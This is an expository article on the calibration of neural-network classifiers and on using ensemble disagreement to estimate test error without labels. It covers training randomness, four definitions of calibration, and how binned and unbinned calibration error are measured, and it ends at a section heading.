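# Calibration of neural network confidence, and ensemble disagreement as an estimate of test error

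## Test error, ensembles and disagreement

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural network classifiers also give a probability for every class, and a network is calibrated when those probabilities match how often the classes turn out to be right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, proved that if an ensemble (a group of networks trained separately on the same task) is calibrated, two of its members disagree, on average, exactly as often as one of them errs. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, so new, unlabelled data are enough to estimate the error rate if the ensemble is calibrated.

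### Classifiers and softmax probabilities

Suppose there are K classes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that recurs throughout this literature, has ten, among them cats, frogs and trucks. A K-class classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label, h(x), out of the K. The last layer of a neural network produces K scores z₁, …, z_K, one per class. These can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

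p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat". Its confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class for the given input.

Softmax outputs are probabilities in the sense that they are non-negative and sum to one, but nothing in the formula ensures that a class with confidence 0.67 is correct 67% of the time. Reducing these probabilities to a label discards information, since a network that gives "cat" 0.67 and one that gives it 0.99 return the same label. Error and disagreement depend only on the labels, whereas calibration concerns the probabilities.

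### Test error and the price of labels

The test error of a classifier is the chance that it labels a fresh input wrongly. If D is the distribution that produces pairs of an input X and its true label Y, then

TestErr(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

The usual way to estimate test error is to run the classifier on a test set of labelled examples not used in training and count the mistakes. Training error is a poor substitute because many modern networks fit their training examples perfectly. Their training error is zero whether they fail on 1% of new inputs or 50%. For these networks, the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) equals the test error.

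Estimating a classifier's accuracy by counting its mistakes takes a fair number of labels. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), on the order of ln(1/δ)/α² fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate accuracy to within α with probability 1 − δ. Ignoring constant factors, a margin of five percentage points at 95% certainty takes about 1,200 labels, and a margin of one point takes about 30,000. The examples must also come from the kind of data the classifier will be used on, so a new camera or hospital may require a new set.

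The cost of labelling adds up when the labeller must be an expert. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a physician mark the passages in radiology reports that rule out a finding. They timed the physician on a small batch and extrapolated to the 4,200 reports in their training set. A language model, GPT-5.3 Chat, labelled the reports for about $0.018 each. They estimated that it became cheaper than an expert once the expert's wage passed a threshold somewhere between $0.64 and $1.50 an hour. However, smaller models trained on language models' labels did slightly worse than those trained on human labels, and if such labels were used to estimate a classifier's error, the labeller's mistakes would be hard to tell from the classifier's. Privacy, which Jiang and colleagues mention, can also make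 labels impossible to obtain. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, add that people who have good labels would ideally use all of them for training.

Unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, but they cannot replace labels in general. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* proves that, for two-class problems, an estimator of a classifier's inaccuracy needs at least as many labelled points as the VC dimension of the set of possible labelling rules, however many unlabelled points it has. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Two candidate rules can match on every labelled point and differ elsewhere. A learner that has seen only the labelled points behaves identically whichever rule is true, so its answers on unlabelled points cannot show which one is, though its error may be very different in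 the two cases. Any method that estimates error from unlabelled data alone therefore needs a further assumption, which in the work on disagreement is calibration.

### Why two training runs give two networks

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights, takes the training examples in small batches, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce the error. Jiang and colleagues separate three sources of randomness in this process: the initial weights, the order of the examples, and the training sample itself, since two networks may learn from different draws of the same kind of data. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several more. Programmers often alter the training images at random, for example by flipping or cropping them (data augmentation), or switch off random parts of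 the network during training (dropout). The low-level software that runs on graphics chips is also not exactly repeatable, because it is optimized for speed.

Summers and Dinneen found that varying a single source of randomness made two training runs disagree about as often as varying every source at once. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 while holding the other sources fixed. The networks classified about 90.0% of test images correctly. Two copies that differed only in their initial weights gave different labels to 10.7% of the images. The figure was 10.6% when only the order of the data varied, 10.5% when only the chip's arithmetic varied, and 10.7% when everything varied.

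The effects of the sources of variation do not add up because almost any disturbance is enough to make trained networks disagree. When Summers and Dinneen changed only one weight, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, pairs of trained networks differed on 10.6% of images. In one pair, the networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data, though both ended near 90%. The same change to linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, altered none of their test predictions.

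Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, got a similar result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the original and altered networks differed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). In short training runs, changing the weight produced differences of 7.0–7.5%, while new seeds produced about 8.5%. So the sources of variation are interchangeable only after enough training.

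Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that this sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds, and that networks already trained on other data are orders of magnitude more stable than networks that start from random weights. They looked at weights, loss and internal activity rather than labels, but the finding gives a reason to expect less variety among networks that share a pre-trained starting point. The instability also occurs in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds drifted apart during training, and that only the larger ones later drew closer again.

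A training procedure can therefore produce different networks on different runs. A denotes the fixed parts of the procedure, which are the architecture, the settings and usually the training data. Each run of A draws a network at random from a distribution H_A over possible networks, and two independent runs give networks h and h′. If the training sample is also random, H_A includes that variation too.

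Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with one recipe, an unusually large sample from such a distribution. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by only 1.4 points. Results on a single image could vary much more between networks. For test image 776, 21,736 of the networks (36.2%) gave the right label and the others gave a wrong one.

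The same pattern appears in medicine, where a patient's diagnosis can depend on the random seed used to train the classifier. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 classifiers for each combination of medical image dataset and network design, varying only the initial weights of the last layer. Nearly all were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of test samples on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

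### The disagreement rate and two kinds of ensemble

The disagreement rate of two networks is the share of inputs to which they give different labels:

Dis(h, h′) = P[h(X) ≠ h′(X)]

The formula's appeal is that it does not use the true label Y. The rate measures disagreement between two models, so it differs from the figures of Lockfisch and colleagues, who counted every sample on which 50 models were not unanimous. If 49 models agree on a sample and one dissents, the sample counts in full in their figures, but few pairs drawn from the 50 would disagree on it.

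An ensemble combines many draws from H_A into one set of probabilities, and there are two common ways to do it. The first takes the label from each network and counts votes. The vote share of class k for input x is the fraction of independently trained networks that predict k:

q_k(x) = P[h(x) = k], with h drawn from H_A

For image 776, the vote share of the correct class is 0.362. The vote share is defined over all the networks the procedure could produce, so any finite collection only approximates it. Two networks, for example, can only give vote shares of 0, ½ and 1. The vote share also differs from a majority vote, which keeps only the winning class and discards the fractions.

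A probability-averaging ensemble instead takes the mean of its members' softmax outputs. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes the usual method, which it calls a "deep ensemble": train M networks separately on the full data, run each on the input, and average their probabilities. Five members clearly improve on a single network, and going beyond ten adds little.

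Majority voting and averaging probabilities can even predict different classes. Suppose three networks have to choose between cat and dog, and their confidences in "cat" are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Only the first network votes cat, so cat gets one third of the votes and the ensemble predicts dog. The average probability of cat is 0.57, so the ensemble predicts cat if the probabilities are averaged instead.

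*The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) criticizes voting for losing information, since it uses only the predicted labels. This is not a drawback for studying disagreement, which depends only on those labels. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues therefore uses vote shares. They point out that ensembles in practice typically average softmax probabilities, so evidence that those ensembles are calibrated does not automatically apply to votes.

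### How often two networks could disagree

Two networks that each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 images can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong about it. They never disagree if they give the same wrong labels to the same 100 images, and they disagree on 200 images if their mistakes don't overlap. In general, two networks that each have test error ε can have any disagreement rate from 0 to 2ε, as Jiang and Baek show with the triangle inequality.

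A pair's place in that range depends on how much the two networks' mistakes overlap. Let b be the number of images that both networks get wrong, and d the number of those on which their wrong labels differ. Exactly one network is wrong on 2(100 − b) images, so the total number of disagreements is 200 − 2b + d. If the networks' mistakes were independent, b would be about 10 and the total would be between 180 and 190. The networks must share at least half of their mistakes to disagree on exactly 100 images, because b is then 50 if their wrong labels always match and larger if they sometimes differ.

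It is hard to guess how much two networks' errors overlap. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) describe two opposite expectations. If each network is a separately noisy copy of the truth, two networks should agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth. If networks of one design tend to make the same mistakes, they should agree with each other much more than with the truth. Measured results also vary. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks erred on 10.0% of images and disagreed on 10.7%, while their networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, erred on 28.1% and disagreed on only 20.7%.

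Still, on CIFAR-10 and several other image collections, the disagreement between two networks was close to the test error, or about 100 images in the example. Nakkiran and Bansal found this for pairs trained on separate data, and Jiang and colleagues found it both for such pairs and for pairs trained on the same data. Jiang and colleagues proposed that the ensemble's calibration explains the match.

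## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A single forecast can't show whether the forecaster is calibrated, since a 30% chance is compatible with both rain and sunshine. The same test works for classifiers, with inputs in place of days. But a classifier with ten classes makes ten forecasts for every input, and different ways of grouping them lead to different definitions of calibration. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues requires one of the less common definitions.

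### Calibration in weather forecasting

According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Hallenbeck (1920) may have been the first to give a numerical probability for a clearly defined future event. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints Hallenbeck's record of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, so these forecasts were about right. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so these look too low, though 15 forecasts are too few to be sure.

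The US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities an official nationwide product in 1965. Murphy and Epstein (1967) reviewed ways to evaluate such predictions. They distinguished a forecast's value to its users from its verification, meaning how well predictions match observations. They also described several desirable properties of forecasts and gave an artificial example in which different measures of quality appear to contradict each other.

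Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concentrated on calibration alone. For each probability ω, he takes all the days on which the forecast probability of rain was close to ω and finds the long-run proportion p of those days on which it rained. Plotting p against ω gives the forecaster's calibration curve. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal line p = ω. Machine learning researchers draw the same plot for classifiers and call it a reliability diagram.

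Calibrated probabilities are useful because people can act on them directly. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the probability is above 0.8. That threshold is correct only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

Forecasters cannot confirm their own calibration just by examining their probabilities. Dawid proved that anyone who makes daily forecasts using probabilities that obey the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory that rational belief means obeying those laws, since real forecasts are rarely well calibrated and no realistic forecaster would be so confident. Checking calibration requires comparing the probabilities with outcomes, which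 for a classifier are the labels.

### Four definitions for classifiers

Let p_k(x) be a model's confidence in class k for input x. It can be the softmax output of one network, an average of several such outputs, or the fraction of an ensemble's members that vote for k. Let X be a random input with true label Y. All probabilities below are over the test distribution D, so a model may be calibrated on one kind of data and not on another.

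**Top-label calibration** concerns only the class with the highest confidence. If Ŷ is that class, the condition is that for every value q,

P[Y = Ŷ | p_Ŷ(X) = q] = q

A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its top class has confidence 0.8. Many papers call this "confidence calibration", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes it as the most common form of calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that it turns a problem with many classes into one with two outcomes, since the predicted label is either right or wrong. Gupta and Ramdas use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021).

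**Class-wise calibration** treats the model's confidence in each class as a separate series of forecasts. For every class k and every value q,

P[Y = k | p_k(X) = q] = q

Of the images that the model gives a 0.3 probability of being a frog, 30% must be frogs. These images include ones for which "frog" is only the model's second or third choice. The same must hold for trucks, cats and every other class.

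**Class-aggregated calibration** pools the classes. For every value q that occurs,

Σ_k P[Y = k and p_k(X) = q] / Σ_k P[p_k(X) = q] = q

One way to read the formula is to pair every input with every class, so that a thousand images and ten classes make 10,000 pairs. The class must be the true one in 30% of the pairs with confidence 0.3. If a model gives an image 0.3 for both "cat" and "dog", the image counts twice. Jiang and colleagues introduced this definition because their theorem requires nothing more. The nearest precedent they found was a measure called static calibration, which defined the idea only indirectly.

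*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. For each input, we draw a label at random according to the model's probabilities, then record the model's confidence in that label and in the true label. The model has class-aggregated calibration if the two confidences have the same distribution over many inputs. When the confidences are vote shares, drawing a label this way is the same as picking one network at random and taking its answer.

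**Full calibration** considers all the probabilities together. For every vector (v₁, …, v_K) that the model outputs and every class k,

P[Y = k | p(X) = (v₁, …, v_K)] = v_k

Among inputs for which the model outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), 40% must belong to the first class, 30% to the second and 30% to the third. This condition is also called joint, canonical, strong or multiclass calibration.

### Which kinds of calibration imply which

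Full calibration implies the other three. Suppose a fully calibrated model gives "frog" a confidence of 0.3 on many images, while its probabilities for the other classes vary. Within each group of images that share the same probabilities for every class, 30% are frogs, so 30% of all these images are frogs. The same averaging shows that confidence in the top label is calibrated. Class-wise calibration in turn implies class-aggregated calibration, because if 30% of the pairs at confidence 0.3 are correct in each class, 30% are correct when the classes are combined.

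The converses fail. Full calibration implies top-label calibration, but top-label calibration neither implies nor follows from class-wise or class-aggregated calibration. For example, a model can be top-label calibrated without satisfying either of the other two definitions. Suppose it gives every input the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), when the true frequencies of the three classes are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its top class has confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so the model is top-label calibrated. But the second class has confidence 0.3 and occurs only 10% of the time, which violates class-wise calibration. The model also violates class-aggregated calibration, because no other class has confidence 0.3 to offset the difference. If these probabilities were vote shares, two networks would disagree slightly less often than one of them errs.

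If the third class is a dangerous disease, this model gives it a 10% chance when 30% of patients have it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* warns that a lack of full calibration can matter in safety-critical uses, because the right action may depend on an outcome that is unlikely but severe.

Class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration either, although Jiang and colleagues describe top-label calibration as the weaker of the two. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

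| Confidence in classes 1, 2 and 3 | Inputs that belong to classes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

The model is class-wise calibrated. For example, it gives class 1 a confidence of 0.4 on the 20 inputs in the second and third rows, and 8 of them belong to that class. But it is not top-label calibrated. Its top confidence is 0.4 on the 20 inputs in the first and third rows, where it predicts class 3 and class 1 respectively. It is right on 4 inputs in one row and 3 in the other, or 35% of the 20. The second row doesn't count towards top-label calibration at 0.4 because the top class there is class 2.

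This can happen only when the top confidence is one half or less. A class with more than half of the probability is always the top class, so both definitions group the same inputs when confidence is above one half. This helps explain why Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare. Because class-wise calibration implies class-aggregated calibration, the model in the example also has class-aggregated calibration without top-label calibration. It lacks full calibration, since 40% of the inputs in the first row belong to class 1 but the model gives that class a probability of only 0.3.

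Class-aggregated calibration can hold even when individual classes are badly miscalibrated. A model that gives each of ten classes a confidence of 0.1 for every image always satisfies it, because each image contributes ten image-class pairs and exactly one is correct. But if every image shows a cat, the model fails class-wise calibration, because "cat" has confidence 0.1 and is always correct.

Errors can also cancel between classes when there are only two. Suppose a model gives class 0 a probability of 0.3 on half of the inputs and 0.7 on the rest, while the true frequencies of class 0 are 0.4 and 0.8. The model is not class-wise calibrated, since it underestimates class 0 everywhere. To check class-aggregated calibration, collect every case in which either class has confidence 0.3:

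- In the first half of the inputs, this is class 0, which is correct 40% of the time.
- In the second half, it is class 1, which is correct 20% of the time.

The halves are the same size, so the pooled figure is 30%, as class-aggregated calibration requires. At confidence 0.7, class 1 is the true class for 60% of the first half and class 0 is the true class for 80% of the second, which averages to 70%.

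In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues state that class-wise and class-aggregated calibration are identical for two classes. The example above disproves this, because both classes take the values 0.3 and 0.7, so their errors can cancel when pooled. The two definitions do coincide in the appendix's own example, where class 0 has a confidence of 0.1 or 0.2 and class 1 therefore has 0.9 or 0.8. No value occurs for both classes there, so no errors can cancel.

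With two classes, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent, because one probability determines the other. Top-label calibration is not equivalent to them, although Silva Filho and colleagues also state that it is. The model above is top-label calibrated, since its top class always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, but it is not class-wise calibrated. With two classes, top-label calibration is instead equivalent to class-aggregated calibration, apart from ties at exactly one half.

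### Calibration and accuracy

A calibrated model can be useless. Suppose 60% of the images in a collection show cats, 30% dogs and 10% frogs. A model that ignores its input and always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) satisfies all four definitions, but it predicts "cat" for every image. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as each day's forecast. Conversely, a model that is always right but always has a confidence of 0.7 is poorly calibrated.

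The Brier score is a common measure of the quality of probabilities. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The average score is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual class frequencies among inputs given those probabilities. Refinement loss is the rest of the score, and it arises when the model gives the same probabilities to inputs of different classes.

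Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten inputs and three classes. The model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for four inputs, three of which belong to class 1 and one to class 2. It outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the other six, of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The model's Brier score is 0.71, the sum of a calibration loss of 0.19 and a refinement loss of 0.52. Replacing each output with the actual class frequencies in its group, (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.17, 0.50, 0.33), removes the calibration loss and lowers the Brier score to 0.52.

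A model that always outputs the overall class frequencies, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), would score 0.64 on the same inputs, all of it refinement loss. It scores better than the original model, which separates the inputs to some extent but is badly calibrated, and worse than the corrected model.

A calibrated ensemble can have a high or low error rate, and its confidence is lower when the error is higher. This is useful for estimating test error, because a method that worked only for accurate ensembles would require assuming much of what it is meant to estimate.

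### Groups and single inputs

Calibration is a property of groups of inputs, so a calibrated probability need not be right for any one input. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, the corrected model gives the same probabilities, (0.17, 0.50, 0.33), to six inputs. Two of the inputs have features for which classes 1 and 2 are equally likely and class 3 never occurs. The other four have features for which classes 2 and 3 are equally likely and class 1 never occurs. The model is fully calibrated even though its probabilities are correct only for the six inputs together, and not for either kind of input.

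Gupta and Ramdas argue that top-label calibration is especially hard to interpret for this reason. They imagine two equally common types of patient. A model diagnoses disease 1 in the first type and disease 2 in the second, both with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the model is top-label calibrated, but the 0.6 would badly mislead a patient with either diagnosis.

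They therefore propose a stricter condition, which groups inputs by the predicted class as well as its confidence:

P[Y = Ŷ | Ŷ, p_Ŷ(X) = q] = q

A patient who is told "disease 1, with probability 0.6" could then conclude that 60% of patients who hear the same thing have disease 1.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version of the problem in a real network, the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. Among test images with a top confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence was 0.545 and the accuracy was almost the same. But the network was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class, and about 90% when it predicted another. The differences were smaller at high confidence, where most of the images were. Between 0.9 and 1, confidence and accuracy differed by about 0.01 overall and by about 0.05 for one of the classes.

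Grouping by predicted class still leaves many ways for errors to cancel. Dawid therefore considers any subset of days that one can pick out before knowing whether it will rain on them. A forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated over all days. But if wet days tend to follow wet days, comparing forecasts with outcomes only on the days after rain would show that it rains more often than forecast.

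Calibration compares forecasts only with what happened, so it does not require a true probability for each input. It is unclear what such a probability would mean. Dawid discusses a proposal to define the true probability of rain on a given day as the frequency of rain on all days that are identical in every relevant respect, but doubts that anyone could pick out such days in practice, or that different forecasters would choose the same ones.

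The label of a clear photograph isn't random, so the vote share of 0.362 for the correct class of Jordan's test image 776 describes the networks, not the image. Class-aggregated calibration requires only that, among all pairs of an image and a class with a vote share near 0.36, the class is correct about 36% of the time.

### Why full calibration is hard to check

To check full calibration directly, a researcher needs many labelled inputs for each vector of probabilities, and the number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of classes. In an ensemble of ten networks, each class's vote share is a multiple of 0.1. The ten votes can divide in 11 ways between two classes, 66 ways among three, 1,001 among five and 92,378 among ten. CIFAR-10 has ten classes but only 10,000 test images, so most of the possible vectors must be missing from its test set.

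The other definitions need far fewer groups. With ten networks and ten classes, class-wise calibration has 11 possible vote shares for each class, or 110 groups. Class-aggregated calibration has 11 groups. Top-label calibration has 10, because the winning class must have at least one vote.

Networks agree on most images in an easy collection, so a few vote vectors account for much of the data and are easy to check. The images on which the networks disagree are harder to check, because they can be scattered over thousands of vectors with only one or two images each.

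Better statistical methods cannot remove the difficulty in general. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to distinguish perfect full calibration from a substantial departure grows exponentially with the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify even with four or five classes. The work of checking class-wise calibration grows only linearly with the number of classes, though *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) notes that this can still be a problem when there are very many classes.

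Researchers can instead check some of the consequences of full calibration. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) suggests, for example, looking at the five largest probabilities, or merging classes into a few groups and testing the groups' probabilities. A model that fails such a test is not fully calibrated, but one that passes may still have errors that cancel out when the test combines them.

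The theorem on disagreement requires only class-aggregated calibration, so it does not depend on this check. With ten networks, class-aggregated calibration involves at most 11 groups, however many classes there are. Researchers still need labels for each group and must decide how to combine the groups' deviations into one number.

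## How calibration error is measured

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence in its top label and how often that label is right. ECE is easy to compute from a labelled test set, but the result depends on how one groups the test inputs. The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which suits the theorem on disagreement, also depends on this grouping.

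### The reliability diagram and the ECE

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images. Its confidence in the top label is 0.9 for 60 of them, and it gets 48 of these right. For the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and it gets 26 right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, so this classifier has two points, at (0.9, 0.80) and (0.6, 0.65). The classifier is overconfident at 0.9, so that point lies below the diagonal, and slightly underconfident at 0.6, so that point lies above it.

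The ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, where each point counts in proportion to its share of the images:

0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

The absolute values keep overconfidence and underconfidence from cancelling. Over all 100 images, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, a difference of only 0.04.

Real networks rarely give exactly the same confidence twice, so researchers put similar confidences together in bins:

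1. For each test input, record the confidence in the top label and whether that label is right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins, usually 10 to 20 of equal width.
3. In each bin b, compute the share of right labels, acc(b), and the average confidence, conf(b).
4. Average the gaps over the bins. If n_b of the N inputs fall in bin b, then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Naeini and colleagues introduced the measure in 2015. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that the original definition left open how to choose the bins and how to handle more than two classes. Most researchers have followed Guo and colleagues (2017), who used equal-width bins and the top predicted label.

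The binned formula is an estimate of an ideal quantity, the true or unbinned ECE:

E |P[Y = Ŷ | p_Ŷ(X)] − p_Ŷ(X)|

Here the accuracy at each confidence is the one that an unlimited supply of test data would give, and there are no bins.

### Sampling error and cancellation

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two faults in the binned estimate. Random variation in each bin's averages tends to make the estimate too high, while opposite errors within a bin can cancel out and make it too low.

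A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true calibration error of zero, but its measured ECE is usually higher because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. If a bin holds 100 images, all with confidence 0.8, the classifier will get about 80 right, but seldom exactly 80. The standard deviation of the accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, and the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.03. The ECE uses absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel. If every bin were like this one, the ECE would be about 0.03 on average. With 10,000 images per bin, it would be about 0.003. For comparison, Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.024 for a CIFAR-10 network before any correction.

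Binned ECE can miss overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel within a bin. In one example, a two-class model has confidence 0.52 in its top label for 450 inputs and is wrong on all of them. It has confidence 0.58 for another 550 and is right on all of them. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 inputs fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the binned ECE is 0.003. The unbinned ECE is about 0.465.

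With unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma prove this and show that for any choice of bins there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy, after adjusting its confidences by Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to labelled data. They measured a root-mean-square version of the calibration error on 25,000 other images. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but finer bins gave at least twice that. They found the same pattern with the ECE.

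Using more bins reduces cancellation but adds noise. Equal-width bins make this tradeoff harder because networks are usually very confident, so most test images fall into the one or two highest bins. Those bins largely determine the ECE, and the middle bins hold too few images to give reliable estimates.

The choice of calibration measure can change which correction method looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight ways of correcting a network's confidences on CIFAR-10 and ranked them with 32 versions of calibration error. Temperature scaling, which divides all of the class scores by one constant before the softmax, ranked first by the usual ECE but fourth when the measure covered the confidence in every class, one class at a time.

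### Why the unbinned ECE is unstable

Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of two equally common inputs, a, whose label is always 0, and b, whose label is always 1. A model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If the probabilities change to 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b, the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.49, because each probability now belongs to a single input whose label never varies.

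The binned calibration error is also unstable in this example. The error is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because 0.49 and 0.51 share the middle bin, but it rises to 0.49 with an even number, because a boundary at 0.5 separates them.

A neural network is likely to give a slightly different confidence for every photograph, as in this example. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect the unbinned ECE to greatly overstate how far such a network is from calibrated. The unbinned ECE is also impossible to estimate in general, since no finite test set has several images at each exact confidence. Kumar and colleagues note that one could estimate it by assuming accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, but nobody can check that assumption in practice.

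Vote shares from a small ensemble largely avoid this difficulty, because they have only a few possible values and a large test set will contain many examples with most of those values. But the vote shares in the theorem on disagreement can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Equal-mass bins and bias correction

One simple fix is to sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of predictions. These equal-mass bins are narrow where the data are dense and wide where they are sparse. Nixon and colleagues tested how consistently a measure ranked the correction methods as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same equal-mass bin can still cancel out. When Kumar and colleagues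 used 15 equal-mass bins in their ImageNet test, the measurement missed at least half of the error.

Another repair subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. It works on squared gaps, for which the uncorrected estimate is

Σ_b (n_b/N) (acc(b) − conf(b))²

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting research:

Σ_b (n_b/N) [(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1)]

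The subtracted term estimates the sampling variance of the accuracy in the bin. For a calibrated classifier with 100 images at confidence 0.8, the squared gap and the subtracted term both average 0.0016, so the estimate averages zero.

For the classifier with 60 images at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, the uncorrected estimate is 0.0070 and the corrected one is 0.0030, so more than half of the apparent squared error is expected from chance. The group at 0.6 contributes a negative amount to the corrected estimate because 26 right answers out of 40 are well within the normal variation around the expected 24.

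Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labelled inputs needed for an accurate estimate grows in proportion to B without the correction and to √B with it. After the correction, the remaining errors in different bins can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel. The formula divides by n_b − 1, so every bin must contain at least two inputs. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes the same limit for a similar estimator.

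Without a correction, the bias fades only if bins hold more inputs as the test set grows. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of the squared estimate becomes negligible when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of inputs. It also cites earlier work which found that no method can remove the bias of estimates based on absolute gaps, like the usual ECE, without extra assumptions.

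*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that predicts the model's accuracy at each confidence. Ordinary binned ECE is a special case in which the function is a histogram. For absolute gaps, the estimate is unbiased as long as the function correctly identifies where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, even if its accuracy predictions are imprecise. Mistaking one for the other affects the estimate in proportion to the miscalibration at that confidence, so such mistakes have little effect where the model is nearly calibrated.

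*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) avoids choosing bins by using running totals. The method sorts the predictions by confidence and adds up outcome minus confidence for each one, divided by the number of predictions. In the example with 100 images, the total reaches (26 − 24)/100 = 0.02 after the group at 0.6. The group at 0.9 adds (48 − 54)/100 = −0.06, which leaves −0.04. A calibrated model's total stays near zero throughout, so the total's largest distance from zero, or the distance between its highest and lowest points, can measure miscalibration.

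### The calibration part of the Brier score

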